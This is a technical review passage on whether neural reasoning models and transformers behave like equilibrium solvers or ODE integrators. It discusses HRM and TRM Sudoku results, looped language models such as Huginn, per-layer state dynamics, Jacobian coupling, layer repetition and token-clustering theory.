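*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) tests the premise most directly, by following HRM's state from segment to segment. On the Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles, once HRM found a correct answer, it kept that answer through all the remaining segments. According to Ren and Liu, *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Ge, Liao and Poggio, 2025) had already confirmed the fixed-point property on these puzzles.

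HRM failed on much easier puzzles. Ren and Liu blanked out a single row or cell in completed Sudokus, and HRM stayed stable on only about 75% of them. On some it found the right answer in the first segments and then changed it to a wrong one, and on a few it never filled in the one missing cell.

They suggest that training is responsible. The training data contains extremely hard puzzles and finished solutions but few nearly complete boards, so the model gets little training in leaving a good state unchanged. Adding a copy of every training puzzle with some of the hidden cells filled in removed the failures on easy puzzles and raised accuracy on the hard ones from 55.0% to 59.9%.

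A second problem is that HRM has false fixed points. Averaged over many puzzles, the loss falls smoothly from one segment to the next, but on a single puzzle it usually stays level for many segments and then drops to zero almost at once. During this plateau, the state often hovers near a point that attracts it but encodes a wrong answer. Some runs escape and others never do. In one example, Ren and Liu started the model from many states around a true and a false fixed point, and each run moved towards the nearer one. Runs that started nearer the true point reached the solution in one or two segments. The false point was a shallow minimum in the number of broken Sudoku rules, so nearby boards broke more rules even though a correct board lay beyond them.

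This is path dependence in the sense of Anil and colleagues, although Ren and Liu did not compute the alignment score. To remedy it, they gave the model more starts by relabelling the digits of each puzzle in nine ways and running ten versions of the model saved at different points in training. They then took a majority vote among the runs that halted.

| Version of HRM | Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme |
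|---|---|
| Original | 55.0% |
| With simplified training puzzles | 59.9% |
| With ten saved versions | 64.2% |
| With relabelled digits | 73.2% |
| All three | 96.9% |

The last figure comes from many runs per puzzle, so it isn't directly comparable with TRM's 87.4%. The plots of the state compress a very large vector into two dimensions, so some movement may not be visible. The evidence from the easy puzzles doesn't depend on the plots, because the answers themselves change. HRM's states do often settle, but its training method also assumes that the model stays at the correct answer once it has found it.

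### Solving for the fixed point in a puzzle

Work on equilibrium puzzle solvers continued after the failed trial with TorchDEQ. In *Solve the Loop*, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) present the Attractor Model, in which an ordinary transformer proposes an answer and a second, usually smaller module refines it. A solver applies the second module repeatedly, giving it the proposal at every step, until the state nearly stops changing.

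*Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) collects results for this and other designs. Together with those of Jolicoeur-Martineau, they give this comparison:

| Model | Weights | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27M | 55.0% | 74.5% |
| TRM with attention | 7M | 74.7% | 85.3% |
| TRM without attention | 5M (19M for mazes) | 87.4% | 0.0% |
| Attractor Model | 7M | 54.3% | 46.7% |
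| Attractor Model | 27M | 91.4% | 93.1% |

Solving for the fixed point worked very well with the larger network and badly with the smaller one, whereas TRM got worse when Jolicoeur-Martineau added layers. So the comparison doesn't show which approach is better in general.

The Attractor Model uses the same one-step gradient that lowered TRM's score by about 30 points. This shortcut may do less harm here because the solver starts from a good proposal and gets close to the fixed point, but the experiments don't test this. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad found that the first module's proposal moved closer to the fixed point as training went on, and by the end they could remove the solver at test time with little drop in performance. The iteration, like HRM's outer loop on ARC-AGI, seems to have been most useful during training.

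A designer can also rule out false fixed points by strengthening the input injection. *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* proves that when each step mixes in enough of the input, the state approaches a single fixed point from any start. The required strength depends on the layer and on the input. The drawback, as with the most tightly bounded Lipschitz MDEQ, is that the layer makes little use of its earlier steps.

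A third design combines a fixed point with an outer loop. In *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*, Salvatori and Forasassi (2026) close a short chain of layers into a ring and let its state relax to an equilibrium, which they prove is the fixed point of a DEQ with the same layers. On Sudoku-hard, a different collection from Sudoku-Extreme, the network solved harder puzzles by running for more steps than in training, and reached 97% accuracy. A version that solves a series of equilibria, each with the previous answer as an extra input, reached 99.3% with a tenth of the weights. Each equilibrium then only has to improve the previous answer.

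### Looped language models

The same question arises at a larger scale in language models that repeat a block. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained Huginn, the 3.5-billion-weight model whose states approach fixed points, on 800 billion tokens. They report that running more loops at test time improves its results on reasoning benchmarks, sometimes dramatically, up to the point where it uses as much computation as an ordinary model with 50 billion weights. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), this took up to 50 loops.

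Huang and colleagues measured convergence in Huginn separately for each token, counting a token as settled once its state changed by less than 2% per loop for the rest of the run. Tokens settled after different numbers of loops, and a later token often settled before an earlier one. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad cite a 2026 analysis by Blayney and colleagues, which found that the states of the vast majority of tokens in looped models eventually reach a fixed point.

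As with the image generator VIAR, a state could pass this test while still drifting slowly. Growth of 1.9% per loop, for example, would more than double it in 40 loops. A better check uses the model's memory. When a transformer generates text, each attention layer stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token so that later tokens can attend to it. A looped model normally stores a separate set of these vectors for every loop. If the earlier tokens have settled, the set from the last loop should work for every loop.

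Huang and colleagues report that this substitution barely changes Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, but ruins the accuracy of Ouro, whose states don't approach fixed points. They also tried it on their own model with 1.6 billion weights. When training always used five loops and backpropagated through all of them, the substitution cut accuracy from 50.6% to 21.2%. When training used varying numbers of loops, the substitution did little harm and cut the number of stored vectors to a third.

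Convergence keeps a model from getting worse with extra loops, but it doesn't make the model keep improving. Huang and colleagues trained some models with a random number of loops, five on average, and these predicted text well at every number of loops. With five loops, they did slightly worse than models always trained with five, but those models deteriorated when run for 64. The largest model in the main comparison was most accurate on GSM8K with six loops, though its training could draw up to 64. This fits the theory of Liu and colleagues, in which extra iterations bring the output closer to a fixed target and then stop helping.

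Another 2026 model, Parcae, is designed to keep the loop stable. It multiplies each entry of the old state by a learned number between 0 and 1 before adding the input. This keeps the carried-over state from growing, but the transformer block that follows can still increase the distance between states, so the rule doesn't guarantee a fixed point. In tests by Huang and colleagues, Parcae's rule gave 2.5% lower perplexity than Huginn's injection method in models with 100 million weights, and less than 1% lower in models with 400 million.

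A model can also work through a problem in words before answering, instead of running extra loops. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) reports that Huginn did significantly better on GSM8K when it wrote out its steps than when it only ran more loops. The paper found little evidence that the loops carried out a similar chain of steps internally.

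## How states move through the layers of language models

Looped language models apply the same weights on each pass, so their states often approach fixed points, as Huang and colleagues found in Huginn. An ordinary language model runs each layer once, and each layer has its own weights. The ODE account of such a model requires that each layer change the state only a little (small steps) and that nearby layers change it in similar ways (smoothness). The equilibrium account requires that the state stop changing (convergence). Studies of trained models often find one of these three properties, which is easy to mistake for another.

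### Tokens as interacting particles

A transformer keeps one vector for each token, and each of its layers adds to that vector twice:

a = Attention(Norm(h))
m = MLP(Norm(h + a))
next h = h + a + m

Norm rescales a vector to a standard length, and the MLP is a small network that acts on each token separately. Each layer adds its corrections to the old state, so a token's successive states form a path from the vector for the word to the vector from which the model predicts the next word.

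Attention makes these paths depend on one another. The correction a is a weighted average of vectors computed from the token and those before it, with more weight on those that match it better. The tokens therefore behave like particles that exert forces on each other, and Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks*, count transformers among such interacting particle systems. For token i the corresponding differential equation is

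dx_i/dt = F(x_i, all the tokens, t) + G(x_i, t)

where F is attention and G is the MLP. A real layer computes m after attention has already changed the state, so it takes an Euler step for F and then another for G.

The time t appears in F and G because each layer has its own weights, which is why *Chaos in reason* (2026) calls the path through the layers non-autonomous. Because the weights differ, a fixed point also has no obvious definition. Suppose one layer maps z to 0.5z + 3 and the next maps it to 0.5z + 1. The first leaves 6 unchanged, but the second moves 6 to 4. To stay at rest, a state would have to be a fixed point of every remaining layer, and those layers would then do nothing for that input.

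### How far each layer moves the state

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured the angle between each token's states before and after every layer of Pythia-410m, an open model with 24 layers. The first and last layers turned the state by nearly 90°. For 99.6% of tokens, each layer in between turned it by a similar amount, roughly 26°. The other 0.4%, mostly the first tokens of documents, hardly moved in the middle layers. Across the Pythia family, the average turn in the middle layers shrank roughly in proportion to one over the number of layers, as Euler steps towards a fixed end time do. (Pythia models also differ in width, so depth may not explain all of the change.)

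This is good evidence that steps get smaller with depth, but 26° is not a small step. Twenty-two turns of 26° add up to about 570°, but two directions can differ by at most 180°, so the path must bend a great deal.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measures the length of each layer's correction relative to the length of the state. In Llama 3.1 70B, on ten school math problems, this ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half of the network, fell sharply around the middle, and rose again in the last few layers.

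The ratio of a correction's length to the state's length can fall while the state keeps moving. The state grows longer as corrections accumulate, but the corrections need not grow with it, because each layer receives a rescaled copy of the state. If a state has length 100 and each layer adds 1 in the same direction, each step changes it by at most 1%, but after 40 layers it has moved 40 units.

The state also tends not to converge by the end of the network. *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (2026) compared open-weight models of several designs and found that the final layer tends to move the state farther than the middle layers do. If the state had converged, the final layer would not move it so far.

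Csordás and colleagues also compared a shallow model with a deeper one, the versions of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion and 14 billion weights. They trained a linear map from every layer of the small model to every layer of the large one and measured how well each map predicted the larger model's states. The predictions were best between layers at the same relative depth, such as the halfway layers of the two models. The larger model seems to spread the same kind of computation over more, smaller steps. Two solvers following one differential equation with different step lengths would produce this pattern, but so would any networks that split a fixed amount of work evenly among their layers.

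### Whether nearby layers push the same way

High cosine similarity between the states of neighbouring layers is evidence that the steps between them are small, but not that the path is smooth. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports such similarity in LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in masked words instead of predicting the next one, and calls the pattern smoothness. But if a state of length 10 moves one unit sideways in one layer and one unit back in the next, neighbouring states have a cosine similarity of 0.995 even though the two steps are exact opposites.

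A more direct test is to compare the corrections themselves. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues found that the angle between the corrections of neighbouring layers was typically large, which they took as a sign that the layers do not follow smooth dynamics. They interpret most layers as similar shallow networks that each make a rough version of the same improvement, with errors that partly cancel.

But a path that looks rough from one layer to the next can still have a smooth average. Suppose each correction has a shared part of length 1 and an independent random part of length 2. The angle between two corrections is then about 78° (a cosine of 1/5). Over 100 layers, the shared parts add up to 100 and the random parts to only about 20. The corrections could therefore approach an average vector field, as in Chizat's theorem on ResNets with independent starting weights.

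To help interpret results from language models, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained small residual networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer network. When the 128-layer network's layers had independent weights, the small networks' loss fell in proportion to one over their depth. When its layers shared weights, which made its dynamics smooth, the loss fell at that rate early in training, but in proportion to one over the cube of depth after longer training. In about 200 results reconstructed from the Chinchilla language models, the depth-dependent part of the loss fell with an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3. This is consistent with layers that have independent weights, but also with smooth dynamics in models that have not finished training.

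### Coupled Jacobians

The strongest evidence for smoothness comes from Aubry, Meng and colleagues' *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (2024). They computed the Jacobian J of each layer's correction in more than 30 trained models. The singular value decomposition of J is USVᵀ, where the columns of V are input directions, the columns of U are the output directions to which J sends them, and S contains the amount by which J stretches each one.

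To compare two layers, Aubry and colleagues take the K most strongly stretched input and output directions of one layer, V′ and U′, and express the other layer's Jacobian in them:

A = U′ᵀJV′

If the layers share these directions, A is diagonal and contains J's own K largest stretch factors. The coupling score is 1 − d/s, where d is the size of the difference between A and the diagonal matrix of those factors, and s is the sum of the factors. For example, suppose one layer stretches the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 1. An identical layer scores 1. A layer that stretches them by 1 and 2 instead gives d = √2 and s = 3, so it scores 1 − 0.47 = 0.53.

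Layers were coupled in trained models but not in models with random weights. In two Pythia models, coupling grew throughout training and became strongest between adjacent layers. Across models, average coupling predicted benchmark scores with an R² of 0.8, better than the number of weights, the depth or the width did. Further training raises both coupling and scores, so the correlation doesn't show that coupling makes a model better.

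Coupling is compatible with the large angles between corrections. If two layers compute Jh + b and Jh + c, their Jacobians are identical, but their corrections may point in very different directions. Aubry and colleagues' own measure of straightness also suggests rough paths. They scaled every step to length 1 and divided the number of steps by the distance between the path's two ends, so a straight path scores 1. Randomly initialized models averaged 6.54 and trained ones 4.25. In a 40-layer network, independent random steps would score about 6.3. A score of 4.25 means that the average cosine between two steps is only about 0.03, so training straightens the path slightly.

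The trained models also show little sign of convergence. In most of them, the length of the state grew roughly exponentially with depth. Aubry and colleagues explain this with an idealized case in which every layer has the same Jacobian and uses the same directions for input and output. Each layer then multiplies the state's component along direction j by 1 + s_j, where s_j is the stretch factor for that direction. The state grows exponentially in length while slowly turning towards the direction with the largest stretch factor. The last layer makes a large turn, which would conflict with even this convergence in direction.

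*An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) extends to transformers the guarantee that weights varying smoothly with depth lead to an ODE limit. If the weights don't approach a single function of depth as layers are added, each network still stays close to some ODE built from its own weights, but a deeper network may need a different one. A single trained model therefore can't show whether an ODE limit exists, however regular its layers look.

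### Transformers with weights that vary smoothly

Designers can build this smoothness into a model. In *Neural ODE Transformers*, Tong, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) replaced the separate weights of each layer with functions of a continuous depth t. A small network turns t into a list of numbers, and a linear map turns that list into each weight matrix. Each matrix is a weighted sum of fixed matrices, with coefficients that change smoothly with t. Attention and the MLP act in parallel, so each layer is one Euler step.

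The table gives perplexities, where lower is better. The models in each row have the same depth, width and number of attention heads. The ordinary models are GPT designs, except in the last row.

| Text and size | Ordinary transformer | Weights as functions of depth | Same weights in every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103, small | 22.87 | 22.84 | 36.27 |
| WikiText-103, medium | 23.38 | 21.94 | 32.95 |
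| OpenWebText, small | 22.60 | 22.06 | not reported |
| OpenWebText, medium | 17.85 | 17.67 | not reported |
| OpenWebText, large | 15.64 | 15.43 | not reported |
| OpenWebText, Llama design with 1 billion weights | 10.17 | 9.68 | not reported |

Requiring smooth weights did not hurt performance in these tests. Overfitting by the ordinary medium model accounts for part of the 1.44 gap on WikiText-103. The mixture may also contain more weights than an ordinary stack if it has more matrices than the stack has layers, and Tong and colleagues list memory efficiency as future work. The poor results in the last column do not contradict those of the 2019 DEQ-Transformer, which also used one block throughout but made it about as large as all the ordinary layers together.

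The step length can change after training, as in any neural ODE. Tong and colleagues trained a model with 18 steps on one text collection and continued training on the other with 9, 12, 18 or 24. With LoRA, which trains only small additions to the weights, the versions with 12, 18 and 24 steps did better than an ordinary model that had 24 layers throughout. This shows that the weights at new depths are a useful starting point. The experiment differs from the solver test of Ott and colleagues because the further training could repair any damage from the new step length.

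In the trained network, the eigenvalues of the matrices that control attention rose smoothly through the layers. Tong and colleagues found no clear pattern in the same eigenvalues in ordinary transformers. So a transformer can work with weights that change smoothly from layer to layer, but ordinary transformers don't seem to develop them.

### Late layers that refine the prediction

To test what the later layers of Llama 3.1 70B contribute, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the corrections of all subsequent layers changed. The corrections changed a lot when the skipped layer was in the first half of the network but little when it was in the second. Skipping a second-half layer only for earlier tokens had almost no effect on the corrections for later tokens, apart from a few special layers at the top.

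Skipping one of those layers still changed the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an early layer did. Those layers appear to make separate adjustments to the prediction that later layers do not build on.

The logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an intermediate state, supports this. From about the middle of the network, the intermediate predictions moved steadily closer to the final one. This alone is not evidence of convergence, because the distance must reach zero at the last layer of any network. The timing is more informative, since the distance began to shrink at the same depth where the relative size of the corrections fell.

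An equilibrium solver can also take more steps on harder inputs. Csordás and colleagues looked for something similar in an ordinary stack by computing the average position of the layers that mattered to later tokens. This average didn't rise with the difficulty of math problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that models underuse their later layers across model sizes, training strategies and task demands. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found much the same in protein language models, although in ESM3 the layers with the weakest effects were mostly at the beginning.

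Removing several layers tests more clearly whether the state has converged or is still changing in small steps. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues deleted a block of up to half the layers from some open models, which answered questions almost as well after a little further training. Csordás and colleagues note that math suffers more. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) reports that LLaDA kept 94% of its accuracy on school math problems when it skipped eight layers chosen by an algorithm that avoids consecutive ones, but only 40% when consecutive layers were allowed. On programming problems the figures were 60% and 8%. The algorithm took most of its layers from the first 40–60% of the network, and skipping six to eight layers at even intervals or at random also lowered accuracy a lot. Skipping neighbouring layers would do no harm if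 the state had converged, so the small changes evidently add up.

### Running a layer twice

Repeating layers of a trained model tests both accounts more directly. If a group of layers had brought the state to the group's own fixed point, a second pass through them would leave the state unchanged. If the group were an accurate Euler step, replacing it with several shorter steps over the same total time would change the result little.

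In *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both plain repetition and repetition with smaller steps on released models. Plain repetition usually hurt. With six passes, average accuracy across 16 tasks fell by 17.7 points to 37.9%. They explain this by treating layers as Euler steps. If a group of layers adds 1 to the state, running it twice adds 2, which produces a state that the following layers did not encounter in training. Running the group twice at half the step size keeps the total at 1.

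To take K shorter steps, they replaced the state x with (1 − 1/K)x + (1/K)g(x), where g is the group of layers, and repeated this K times. Their final method mixes in some of the ordinary output. On four middle layers, it raised accuracy by more than 0.3 points in 27 of 45 combinations of model and task, and changed it by 0.3 points or less in 12. The largest gain they highlight was 2.6 points. Treating a longer group as a single Euler step worked less well. For Qwen3-1.7B, using all 28 layers as the group lowered accuracy from 55.5% to 27.8%.

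They trained a tiny network to illustrate why more accurate integration does not necessarily help. Two plain passes raised its error from 0.015 to 2.88. The refined method raised it only to 0.36, still 24 times the original error. With eight steps, the refined method's error rose to 1.04. The layers after the group had learned to use the result of one coarse step, much as the classifiers of Ott and colleagues learned to rely on their training solver.

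Chen, Li and colleagues also tried methods designed to speed up the search for a fixed point, including Anderson acceleration, but none reliably beat the refined steps. They conclude that the middle of a trained transformer is not a contraction in any useful sense.

The modest gains from repeating layers may not justify the extra computation. In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) repeated layers in Qwen3-8B without training, which increased computation per token by 25%. Accuracy rose from 89.4% to 91.4% on school math and from 76.0% to 76.6% on harder math, but neither change was statistically significant. They also added a loop to three base models and then fine-tuned them. The model with 0.8 billion weights scored 48.3%, compared with 44.2% for an identically trained model without the loop, but the models with 4 and 9 billion weights showed no such improvement.

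Other ways of repeating layers have had better results. Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025) found in *Layer Duplication in LLMs* that running the first attention layers two or three times often helped. *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) trains a method called PoLar to choose which layers to skip or repeat for each input. On the first of five test sets, PoLar raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B from 51.1% to 54.6%. These gains show that the standard order of layers is not best for every input, but they are not evidence for or against any of the three properties.

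### Clusters of tokens

The most developed theory of attention as a particle system predicts a kind of convergence. In *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023), Geshkovski, Letrouit, Polyanskiy and Rigollet study a continuous-time transformer with one attention head, no MLP, no normalization and the same weights at every depth. They prove that its tokens gather into clusters over time. Their next paper, *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023), adds normalization, which keeps every token on a sphere.

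Two tokens on a unit circle show how attention can pull states together. In each layer, each token adds to itself the attention-weighted average of both tokens, then is rescaled to length 1. The weight token i gives token j is proportional to e^(βs), where s is the cosine of the angle between them and β sets how sharply attention focuses on similar tokens. With β = 1 and a starting angle of 90°, each token initially puts 27% of its attention on the other. The angle shrinks to 72°, 52°, 32° and 18° over the first four layers, and the tokens converge with more layers.

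With β = 10, each token puts less than 0.005% of its attention on the other. The first layer closes the angle by only 0.003°, and reaching 32° takes more than 2,000 layers. In a network of ordinary depth, the tokens would appear to have settled in two separate places. Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, describes this behaviour in general, with tokens spending a long time in several clusters before they eventually gather. *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) studies a version in which tokens ignore themselves. It finds many fixed points made of clusters, and collapse towards a single one when attention is broad.

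With causal attention, in which a token can use only itself and earlier tokens, simulated tokens instead gathered into two clusters on opposite sides of the sphere. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) reports these simulations, which ran through 200 layers with weights that changed with depth.

Clustering concerns the distances between tokens, while a DEQ converges when its state stops changing from one iteration to the next. Tokens could cluster and keep moving together, or stop moving while far apart. With tied weights the clusters can be fixed points, but if each layer has its own weights, the next layer could separate the tokens again.

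Keeping tokens in different states also helps a language model, because the model would predict the same next word after any two tokens in the same state. Tong and colleagues simulated 40 points in three dimensions under attention alone. Clusters formed when the weights were tied, meaning the same at every depth, but not when the weights grew with depth as they had in the trained model. The simulation left out the MLP, so it shows only that tied weights matter to the prediction that tokens cluster.

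Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026) add training to the theory in *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*. In their model, attention stays fixed and training changes only the MLP. They prove that tokens can cluster in the early layers, stay clustered through the middle and leave the clusters near the end, and that a single training step is enough to cause the escape. Other studies measured large movements in the last layers of real models. Those measurements are consistent with this result but don't confirm it, because they tracked how far each token moved, not how close the tokens were to one another.
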